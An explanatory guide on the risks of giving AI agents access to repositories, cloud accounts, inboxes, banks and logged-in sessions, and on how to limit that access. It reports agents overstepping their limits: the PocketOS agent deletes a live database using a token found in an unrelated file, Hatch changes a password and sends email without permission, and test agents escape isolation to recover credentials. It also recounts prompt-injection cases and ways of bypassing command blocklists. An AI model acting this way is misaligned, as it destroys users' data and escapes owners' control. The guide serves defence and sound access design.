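# Giving AI agents access to accounts, code and logged-in sessions: the risks and how to keep control

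## What it means to give an agent access to accounts and systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses each next action toward a goal set by a user. A language model without tools can only return text, but an agent can edit files, run commands, send requests to other companies' computers and click through web pages. People now connect agents to their source code, cloud accounts, bank accounts and logged-in browser sessions. Each connection gives the agent delegated access, which is permission to act in a system with authority granted by the user.

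*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegating a task also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. A user can sometimes give an agent authority by pasting in a single access key, but responsibility is harder to transfer because nobody can hold a program to account.

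### The agent loop

The model only reads and writes text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the user's own instructions and the request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user.

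According to Bolin, a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The harness then replaces the older text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The text the model works from during the task is all in that window, whether it is the user's request, the contents of a file, an error message or a stranger's forum post. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should get, but relies on the model to follow those labels.

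An agent can use a password without the model receiving it. The harness runs commands on a machine where credentials are already stored, and the commands use them. A credential is anything that proves the right to act in a system, such as a password, key, token or session cookie. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent can run any command that the user could run.

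### One request, four settings

Suppose the owner of a small online shop types "find out why the site is down and fix it" to an AI agent. The owner hasn't said which systems the agent should use, how it should fix the problem or what limits it should follow.

The agent starts with the code repository, which holds the site's source code and its history and is hosted on GitHub in this example. The credential is a personal access token, a long string that a program presents in place of the owner's password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do what its owner can do, further limited by the scope the owner gave it, which is the set of operations and resources the token allows. GitHub therefore treats the agent's requests as coming from the owner's account. The agent reads the past week's changes and finds one that made the site write far more to its database.

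The agent next checks the servers, which the shop rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It gets access with a key that the owner's command-line tools keep in a file. AWS uses the key to establish which identity is making the request, and the policies attached to that identity determine which actions it may take on which resources. AWS receives a valid request from a known identity, with no information about who or what wrote it. The server logs show that the database, which a different company hosts, stopped accepting new data because its storage was full.

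The agent then searches for the error message and opens a thread on a public forum, without sending any credential. *Session management*, MDN's guide for web developers, explains that HTTP, the protocol of the web, has no built-in way to link one request to the next, so a site that wants to recognize a visitor has to add a way to do it. The forum receives little more than a page request from a network address, and the agent can do nothing there in the owner's name. The page that the forum sends back matters more, because it puts text that anyone could have written into the context window next to the owner's request.

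Last, the agent uses the database company's dashboard, open in a browser where the owner logged in that morning. At login, the company's server created a session record and gave the browser an ID for it, which the browser stores in a cookie and sends with every later request. During this logged-in session, the website treats the browser as the user without asking for the password again. The server receives the same requests whether the agent or the owner is clicking. According to *Session Management*, guidelines from the US standards institute NIST, a session should inherit the assurance level of the login that began it. If the owner logged in with a password and a code from a phone, the agent works in a session authenticated by both, without having the password or the code itself.

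The dashboard offers two options, buying a larger plan or deleting old records, and either would bring the site back. The owner has not explicitly authorized either one.

| Setting | Credential | Scope | Lifetime | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Personal access token | Classic token: every repository the owner can reach, within broad scopes. Fine-grained token: chosen repositories and permissions | Up to the owner; a classic token need never expire | Delete the token |
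| Cloud provider | Access key | Whatever the identity's policies allow; for the account's root user, everything | Long-term keys do not expire; temporary credentials last minutes to hours | Delete the key or change the policy; temporary credentials lapse by themselves |
| Public forum | None | Pages open to anyone | One request | Nothing to withdraw, though text already read stays in the context |
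| Logged-in dashboard | Session cookie | Usually whatever the user can do on the site | Until logout or a timeout that the site sets | Log out, or have the site end the session |

Access can last longer than the owner expects. An owner who creates a key for one afternoon's repair and forgets it has granted access indefinitely. Stricter rules introduced later may not cancel existing keys. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* warns that a new limit on token lifetimes blocks non-compliant tokens from the organization but does not revoke them. Closing the browser may not end a session either, because many sites set cookies that survive a restart, as MDN notes. Some sites keep no session record and instead give the browser a signed token that contains everything the server needs. Such a token is hard to revoke before it expires.

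In all three settings with a credential, the service being accessed cannot reliably tell the agent from its owner, unless an organization has given the agent its own identity. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this missing attribution among four recurring failures in how agents log in to services. The paper is a single-author preprint arguing for a new design that has not been fully implemented, but this point follows from how the credentials work.

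### Passwords, tokens, OAuth grants and the Model Context Protocol

A password proves who someone is and usually opens the whole account, including the page for changing the password. An API token is a secret string that programs use to access a service through its API, the interface it offers to software. The owner can often give a token less access than the password gives, and can cancel it without changing the password. Most API tokens work for anyone who has them, from any machine. Ganesan observes that coding agents tend to inherit whatever tokens and keys are in the developer's environment.

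An OAuth grant gives an application access without sharing the user's password. The user logs in at the service itself and consents to a stated scope, and the service issues the application a token with that scope. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that the token's contents are fixed once it is issued, which is a drawback for agents because they can come up with actions that nobody had in mind when setting the scope. NIST also cautions that an access token may stay valid long after the login session has ended and the person has left, and it forbids services to treat the token alone as a sign that the person is present. Logging out of a website therefore does not necessarily disconnect an agent that holds an OAuth token for it.

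The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools, data and services. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, the harness passes the list to the model, and the model calls a tool by name. What the agent can do through the server depends on the credential the server uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) examines GitHub's own server. With a classic token that carries the broad repository scope, the agent gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can write.

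Restrictions in the harness may not extend to these tools. The Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can touch, covers only the agent's own command-line tool, and Bolin notes that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) brings its authorization closer to standard OAuth practice. But Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

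### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. An agent meets this standard only if its effective authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen directly or through any credential within its reach, goes no further than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues show how far an agent's authority can exceed those needs. An agent summarizing the open issues of one GitHub repository needs two read-only tools on that repository, but a classic GitHub personal access token also gives it the other tools and access to every other repository the account can access.

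A narrower token would suit that one task, but the user's next task may be to repair a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may concern a different repository. Issuing exactly the right permission each time would take up much of the user's day. People granted too many permissions even before agents came along. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. The vendor figure deserves some caution, but both findings suggest that excess permissions are common. Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need either. In a test of 544 scenarios cited in the same paper, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

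Unused authority can be harmful even when an agent means well. The classic example is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988 with a case from a shared computer. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in the directory that held the operator's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and the system didn't record on whose behalf the compiler was using its permission.

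An AI agent can be a very capable confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing access it legitimately holds. Ganesan and Parkinson et al. both discuss a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. Another user's agent read the issue, then read that user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request (a proposal to change code). The agent's access token was genuine and allowed every step, so GitHub had no grounds to refuse any of them. Parkinson et al. conclude that a token limited to read access to the public repository would have prevented the attack. Such a token would have restricted what the agent could reach, but the agent could still have been tricked. The infrastructure agents use can have the same problem. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* lists confused deputy attacks in which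 attackers exploit MCP proxy servers.

### How an agent differs from a script

Programs have used powerful credentials for decades. The shop owner could have a script that restarts the web server every night with the same cloud key the agent uses. The key may allow a thousand operations, but the script performs only one. Someone can read the script before it runs, and it will do the same thing every time.

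An agent chooses what to do at run time, so in principle it could use any of the thousand operations. This ability to choose is also why people want agents. An owner who doesn't know why a site is down can't write a script to fix it. Any restriction on the agent's choice of actions therefore makes it less useful to its owner.

Untrusted text makes a coding agent's actions harder to predict. The agent has to read issues, README files and other people's source code, and Ganesan stresses that all of it can contain instructions. Hostile text also compromises badly written scripts, but a script that only counts the lines in a file will not start deleting files because one of those lines contains an instruction to do so.

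Agents also act faster than anyone can follow. Scripts are fast too, but people can check a script before running it, while an agent has no finished plan to check. Some of an agent's steps can't be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns in its guide that no such snapshot exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. The dashboard in the shop example is one of these remote systems.

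### Three causes of harm

Suppose the site comes back up and three years of order records are gone because the agent deleted them through the dashboard. The deletion could have at least three different explanations.

One possibility is that nobody interfered with the agent. It may have mistaken the records for disposable logs, or it may have known what they were and deleted them anyway because that was the fastest way to free storage. The second case is overreach, which means taking an action that the agent is technically able to take but that the user did not intend to authorize.

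In another case, an outsider had planted an instruction in the forum thread for any agent with this error to purge the table. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were the user's instruction.

Or the owner may have granted more access than they realized. They thought the dashboard was for looking at graphs and did not know that the same session could delete data. Tomašev and colleagues write about trust calibration, which means matching trust in a delegate to what the delegate can do. Here the owner may have judged the agent's abilities fairly well but misjudged what the access allowed.

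Ibrahim and Li see a common failure behind such cases: nobody constrained the agent's authority tightly enough while it was running. They are surely right about limiting the damage, since a session without deletion rights would have saved the records in all three stories. But the causes still need separate treatment because other remedies work only on some of them. Clearer instructions reduce overreach but do little against an attacker who also writes instructions, and a filter for planted text cannot catch an honest misjudgment. Neither remedy helps an owner see what they have connected. Causes also combine, as in the GitHub incident, where the injected text did its harm through a token that was far too broad.

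For someone who grants access, or has to judge whether another person granted it safely, the work runs roughly in this order:

- list what the agent can reach, including what the connections allow together
- choose credentials for source code and cloud infrastructure
- settle whether the agent may browse while the user is logged in
- decide on any link to financial accounts, and find out who would bear a loss
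- decide which actions wait for a person's approval
- keep the user's instructions in force through long tasks
- check what the agent remembers between sessions, and what the user has stopped knowing
- arrange how to watch the agent, stop it, undo its actions and withdraw its access

How far anyone should then rely on the agent depends on the evidence for each of these measures.

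## Listing what an agent can reach, and how the exposure adds up

The shop owner thought the database dashboard only showed graphs, but the agent could use the same session to delete three years of orders. The owner would have caught this by listing the agent's connections and looking up what each one allowed, but not by just writing "dashboard" in the list.

The list should cover the agent's effective authority, meaning everything it can actually do, which is often more than its owner remembers giving it. Parkinson and colleagues count this authority in pairs of an operation and a resource, such as "write" and "the shop's code". If an owner connects an agent to one repository but runs it on a laptop that also stores the cloud key, the cloud account belongs on the list too. A complete list is hard to make because tools can have their own credentials and tool servers can keep tokens.

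Agents sometimes find credentials that nobody gave them. Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, describes OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026. In those tests, models got around the controls isolating them from the internet, recovered publicly exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on servers. Cybersecurity tests are an extreme case, and an ordinary coding agent has less reason to look for credentials, but it can still reach any key stored in a file it can read.

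### Making the inventory

Connections are usually in four places: the settings of the agent's app, the harness's list of MCP servers, the files and environment variables on the machine where commands run, and the websites where the agent's browser has a logged-in session. Each connection gets a row. Suppose the shop owner has since added an inbox and a bank account:

| Connection | Credential | Can read | Can change or send | Outside text it takes in | Further accounts it opens |
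|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser, logged out | None | Any public page | Forms and requests to any address | Every page it loads | None at first |
| Email inbox | OAuth grant | All mail, old and new | Replies, new messages, deletions | Anything anyone sends | Every account that sends password resets or login codes there |
| Private repository | Personal access token | Source code, and any secrets left in it | Code, and perhaps the live site | Outside contributions, third-party code | Services whose keys are in the code |
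| Cloud account | Access key | Files, logs, customer data | Servers, storage, sometimes permissions | Logs of what visitors typed | Whatever the servers hold keys to |
| Bank account | Logged-in session | Balances and transactions | Payments | References written by payers | Other accounts under the same login |

The owner should fill in the row with everything the credential allows, even if they want the agent to use only part of it. If a service lets the user grant reading and sending separately, each should have its own row. Kumari points out that a user who gives an agent access to email so it can read messages has not necessarily agreed to let it send any.

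### Why email needs separate treatment

The inbox has the longest entry in the last column because many services treat anyone who receives a code sent to the account's email address as the account's owner. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describes a hacker who asked Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. The chatbot sent a verification code to the new address, the hacker typed it back, and the chatbot displayed a button for resetting the password. This worked because the chatbot never checked who was asking. An agent that reads the owner's real inbox receives such codes without tricking anyone.

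In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava puts email first among the things to be careful about, ahead of passwords and payment details. He warns that an agent with access to the inbox could reset the passwords of the user's bank and shopping accounts. Bhargava co-founded Descope, an identity security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism he describes is real. However, email access alone is not enough to get into an account that also requires a code from an authenticator app.

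Two individual reports suggest that consumer agents go from the inbox into other accounts without any attacker being involved. In August 2026, a Meta employee testing a consumer agent codenamed Hatch reported that it had gone into Gmail and then changed the password for a health-tracking account without permission, according to Kumari, who cites the technology news outlet The Information. Kumari's report doesn't establish how Hatch changed the password, though a reset link from the mailbox is the obvious explanation. Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, relays a tester's complaint that Instinct, a personal assistant made by the startup Spear Street Technology, had pulled a sign-up code from email. Users may want an agent to fetch a code when it is signing them up for something, but the same ability also works on accounts they never mentioned.

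The Information's report on Hatch described other incidents from testing. The agent sent an email without permission, transferred Chase Travel points into a hospitality account when it was supposed to do something else, directed an employee to order from a scam website, and revealed a password stored in a dedicated Gmail account. Most of these look like overreach or error. Meta has reportedly responded by making Hatch stop for approval before sensitive actions and by moving password-reset links and two-factor codes into a separate vault.

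Users can also keep the agent out of their inbox. According to Cadena 3's *Instinct, el asistente de IA viral, ahora cuenta con su propio correo*, Instinct can now have its own email address, and a user who wants to return a product can forward just the order confirmation. This is a big improvement, since the agent sees one message instead of years of mail. However, strangers can still write to the agent's address, and password resets for any account the agent registers with it will go there.

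### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of the rows above are more alarming than any single row. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that a model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (small units of text), so it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

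Willison's example is an email telling the user's assistant to forward all password-reset messages to a given address and then delete them from the inbox. The inbox provides the untrusted text, the private data and the means of sending that data out, and deleting the messages removes evidence the owner might have noticed. Other ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. Any tool that can load an image from a web address can pass data to whoever controls that address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

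Willison lists 17 cases of such attacks on commercial products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a vendor can only do this for its own product. A user who connects one company's email tool to another's browser creates a combination that no vendor has checked. Willison faults the Model Context Protocol for encouraging this.

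Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three and can't be split by starting a fresh context window, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. The post describes three ways to protect an imaginary email assistant from a malicious spam message, each of which gives up something a user would want. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked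 the draft, which restricts C.

Willison's trifecta covers data theft. Meta's version also covers damage in which no data leaves, because it adds "sensitive systems" to the second property and "change state" to the third. If a planted forum post makes the shop's agent purge the orders table, all three of Meta's properties are present, even though no data has been stolen.

Willison welcomed the extension in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but objected to part of it. Meta's diagram had labelled each pair of properties "safe", yet an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could change only things like the contents of a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". This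 answers the objection, but the rule still depends heavily on someone's judgment of what is sensitive. The shop's social media page holds no secrets, but an agent could still embarrass the owner badly by posting there.

The boundary of C is also unclear. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a practitioner's commentary, mbgsec welcomes the hard limits but asks whether changing state includes the agent's own internal state. If an agent with only A and B saves a planted instruction to its memory, a later session with different permissions could read and act on it.

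Filters that detect malicious text are too unreliable to replace such rules. In an October 2025 study summarized by Willison, 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). When the attacks were adapted to each defense, most defenses failed over 90% of the time, although the majority had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations. In a contest, 500 human attackers defeated every defense tested. These results are a year old and are weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed, but they are a good reason not to grant access based on a vendor's detection rate.

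Meta cautions that its rule does not deal with agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that an approval step fails when the user confirms without looking. A session with only B and C contains no text from an attacker, but the agent can still mistake the orders for logs and delete them. Following the rule also means giving up the combination that people often bought the agent for. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that agents already deployed in businesses often have all three of Willison's capabilities.

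### What stays in a session after access ends

Withdrawing a permission stops an agent from reading more data but doesn't remove what it has already read. Suppose the shop owner connects the agent to the bank, has it check some invoices against the statements, disconnects the bank and then asks for a web search on late-payment law. The statements are still in the context window, so a malicious page could get the agent to type them into a form.

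Parkinson and colleagues propose that security properties should be sticky. Once a session has held a permission to read private data, the system treats it as containing private data until someone discards its context. Any helper agents that the agent starts inherit this status, and an agent can't clear it by requesting a new session. Opening a fresh session also doesn't help if the agent reads the same private data again.

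The proposal is stricter than Meta's rule in one case. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then switch to internal systems, as long as its ability to communicate is permanently turned off when it switches. This makes sense because information cannot leave through a channel that closed before the agent read it. Under the sticky scheme, the earlier ability to communicate would stay on the session's record, and the system would refuse the internal access. A rule based on which abilities a session has had is easier to enforce than one that tracks where information went, but it blocks some harmless work.

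An agent can keep copies of a user's data outside its context window, so disconnecting an account may not remove everything the agent can reach. The AI Incident Database records a report by Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, that the agent Instinct summarized her emails three hours after she had disconnected it from her Google account. Instinct had kept copies for later searches. The last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection, so the episode doesn't show that Instinct still had access to her Gmail. Captain Compliance reports that the app later added a setting for deleting such data. In Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a columnist who tried several of these agents advises users to wipe the agent's memory as well as disconnect the accounts. A disconnected service should stay in the inventory until the session has ended and the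 copies are gone.

### Counting the combinations

The shop owner's five connections can be marked for Meta's three properties. The answers depend on the permissions granted, so the table assumes full access to each:

| Connection | Untrusted input | Sensitive data or systems | Power to change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser, logged out | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
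| Private repository | Only if outsiders contribute | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud account | Little, mostly through logs | Yes | Yes |
| Bank account | Very little | Yes | Yes |

Only the inbox clearly has all three properties on its own. If the doubtful entries are counted as "no", 7 of the 10 possible pairs have all three between them: the inbox with any other connection, and the browser with the repository, the cloud account or the bank.

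Direction also matters, because something the agent reads in the inbox may lead it to act in the bank account, which is a different problem from bank data ending up in an email. With n connections there are up to n(n−1) directed routes, since each connection can lead to every other one. Three connections give up to 6 routes, and the shop's five give up to 20. Adding a sixth creates up to ten more, for a total of 30, but shows the owner only one new consent screen.

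Most routes will never matter, and the formula ignores longer chains, but attackers do use routes that nobody planned. Notebookcheck describes a demonstration by the security firm Zenity in which a user asked a browser agent to summarize their inbox. One specially prepared email in the inbox led the agent to share the user's entire Google Drive.

The count also helps the owner decide what to remove. Of the shop's 20 routes, 8 start in the browser or the inbox, where strangers' text comes in. Removing the inbox leaves 12 routes, only 3 of which start in the browser. If the owner then moves web searches to a separate session with no logins, the main session has just the repository, the cloud account and the bank. That leaves 6 routes and no obvious way in for an outsider, though the agent can still do plenty of damage by mistake.

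In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues published a proposal called elastic least privilege, which counts such combinations against a budget. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing uses up the budget, which refills slowly, and when it runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. Some combinations are forbidden however much of the budget is left, including Meta's three properties together.

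The price rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden properties held)

A session with none of the three properties has a multiplier of 1. With one, it is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and with two, it is 1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the system refuses the request before calculating a price.

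The multiplier applies to everything the agent has borrowed, so permissions count for more together than separately. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Suppose an agent starts with no permissions and borrows the right to read bank statements, which are sensitive. This adds 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading a fixed set of public forum pages, which are untrusted, also adds 1.5 units a minute in a session of its own. A single session that does both has two properties and a combined weight of 2, so it adds 2 × 3 = 6 units a minute, twice the total for the separate sessions. The system would block the agent from also borrowing the power to make payments, because that would complete the forbidden set.

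The same paper simulates the GitHub attack described earlier, with a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute. The tricked agent requests one private repository a minute, and because repeated requests also increase how much of the budget it uses, its usage climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets eight repositories, but the remaining budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to be summarizing issues, which is hard to mistake for routine. The system refuses both of the agent's attempts to publish because the session is marked as containing private data. The mark is still there at the second attempt, even though the agent has lost access to the code by then.

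The proposal is untested, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's settings to illustrate the idea. They don't know whether agents would respond to prices, or would save budget by doing the task badly. In the simulation, the flat ban stops the theft, and the prices only limit how much private code the agent can hold and for how long. An owner could adopt the ban today without calculating any prices. The prices might still be useful for the many sessions with two properties, which the ban doesn't cover.

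### Why access accumulates

Most people add connections one at a time, each for a sensible reason. The shop owner connects the repository to fix a bug, the cloud account to look into an outage and the bank to match invoices. The agent usually keeps its access after each task ends, because the owner might need it again and removing it takes effort, and this causes no visible problems.

Consumer agents add to the pressure to grant more access because their main strength is combining information from different apps, as Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* explains. An agent without access to the user's calendar or credit card is little better than a chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. The article puts downloads of Meta's agent Muse at more than 10 million in a little over a month. The columnist who tested Muse and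 its rivals found that they nudge users to share more.

The evidence that unused permissions persist predates today's AI agents. The earlier 1% figure for cloud identities comes from Microsoft's 2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report, which Parkinson and colleagues cite through a Microsoft blog post about new features in its identity products. The figure for GitHub workflows comes from a study Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Both sources show how people grant permissions to staff and scripts, and there is little reason to think the same people are more careful with agents.

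In a 2017 article on limiting the impact of ransomware, malicious software that locks up its victims' files, Parkinson argued that excess permissions persist because the people who hold them never use most of them. If an employee can overwrite every file on a shared drive but only ever opens two folders, nobody has cause to complain. Ransomware running under that employee's account can overwrite the whole drive. An agent that follows a planted instruction or misreads its task can also use permissions that had gone unnoticed for years.

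Adding a last-used date to each row of the inventory makes these permissions easier to find. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing the log regularly, proposing unused permissions for removal and asking the owner about those the agent keeps borrowing. They warn that frequent use shows a permission is needed but doesn't show it is safe to leave in place permanently, and that a series of reasonable additions can add up to far too much access.

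## Choosing credentials for source code and cloud infrastructure

Each connection the owner keeps after the inventory needs a credential. For source code and servers, the owner has six things to decide: whether the agent acts under the owner's identity or its own, how much the credential allows, how long it lasts, whether it reaches the live system, whether deletions take effect immediately, and whether the agent can reach the backups. The easier option is usually the riskier one. PocketOS, a small software company, had the easier option in place for all six, and in April 2026 its agent deleted the company's live database.

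### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It ran on Railway, a cloud platform, and its developers used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's own account, Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing.
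2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
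5. The volume held the production database, meaning the live one, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The events Crane describes happened on Friday 24 April 2026. He wrote on a Saturday that they happened "yesterday afternoon", the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, but on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. PocketOS had been without its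 recent data for about three days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

Railway's post about the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that this was possible because Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The post also says that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Crane quotes Railway documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Either way, PocketOS couldn't access a recent copy by itself.

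### Who was at fault

The agent made the first mistake. Nobody had told it to delete anything, and when it ran into a credential problem, it looked for another credential instead of asking. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession", which got a lot of press attention, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer whether or not that answer matches what produced the action.

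Cursor's safeguards didn't stop the request. Crane cites the guardrails Cursor advertises against destructive commands and the safety rules in the agent's instructions. The rule the agent quoted to him forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of source code, so its wording arguably didn't cover a request to a cloud provider. Crane doesn't say whether his team had set Cursor to ask before running commands.

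The bad guess had serious consequences because of what the token allowed. Crane says every Railway token was effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. The narrower tokens limit where an agent can act, but apart from OAuth grants, Abdelwahab lists nothing that limits what it can do there. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to the live environment might still have been able to delete the service's database.

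Railway's API also carried out the deletion immediately, while its dashboard would have delayed it by 48 hours. PocketOS made things worse by leaving the token in a file the agent could read and by keeping no recent copy of its data outside Railway.

The token and the API seem to have caused most of the damage. Anyone who runs agents for long enough should expect one to guess wrong. This guess would have done Crane very little harm if the token had only allowed changes to domains, or if the API had delayed the deletion, since he contacted Railway within ten minutes. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security similarly calls the incident an access control failure in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*, although his company sells access control.

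### The developer's identity or a separate one

Letting an agent use the developer's own credentials takes no setup, and the agent can do everything the developer can. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should instead have their own identities and act only on authority that a user has delegated to them. In practice, this means a separate account or role for the agent. On GitHub, it can also mean a GitHub App, a registered program with its own permissions.

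When an agent has a separate identity, the service's logs show which actions were the agent's, and the owner can cut the agent off without locking out the developer. It is also easier to start with no permissions and add them as needed than to work out which of a developer's permissions to remove. However, somebody has to create the account, add it to each repository and deal with the requests that fail because nobody thought to grant a permission.

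The agent also has to run somewhere without the developer's credentials. PocketOS's agent used credentials beyond those it was supposed to use, and an agent with its own limited account can do the same on a laptop that holds the developer's keys. Running the agent in a container (a sealed-off environment on the same machine) or on a remote machine solves this if the developer copies in only what the task needs. Developers then lose some of the convenience of an agent that works with their existing tools and settings.

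### Broad or narrow scope

In the earlier GitHub example, a classic token gives an agent access to about 40 tools, but summarizing one repository's issues takes only two. In an illustration by Parkinson and colleagues, the user works with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If each tool worked in each repository, the token would allow roughly 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task would need two of them. In the 2025 incident, text in a public repository led an agent to use some of the other combinations and publish private code.

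A fine-grained token closes off those combinations, but owners who tire of adjusting it for every new task will go back to the classic one. It helps to make a few narrow credentials in advance for the jobs that recur. The shop owner from the earlier sections might set up these four:

| Job | Credential | Lifetime | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a repository's issues | Fine-grained token that reads issues in that repository | A month | Another token for the next repository |
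| Fix a failing build | GitHub App token that writes code in one repository | One hour | Reviewing and merging the fix |
| Investigate an outage | Temporary AWS role that reads logs and metrics | An hour or two | Applying the repair by hand |
| Clean up test servers | Temporary role in a separate AWS account for staging | Until the job ends | Maintaining two accounts |

As a shortcut, some owners grant a broad credential and give the harness a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers tested them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. PocketOS's agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose program for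 contacting web addresses, so a list that blocked only Railway's own delete command would not have stopped it.

### What agents do when a narrow tool fails

Broad credentials would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated tasks and found, as noted earlier, that 6 of 11 agents failed to do so in over 30% of cases. Each task came with six tools, three narrow and three more powerful, and any one of them could complete it. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal HR system or write straight to the employee database, skipping the checks. The simulation made narrow tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent five turns.

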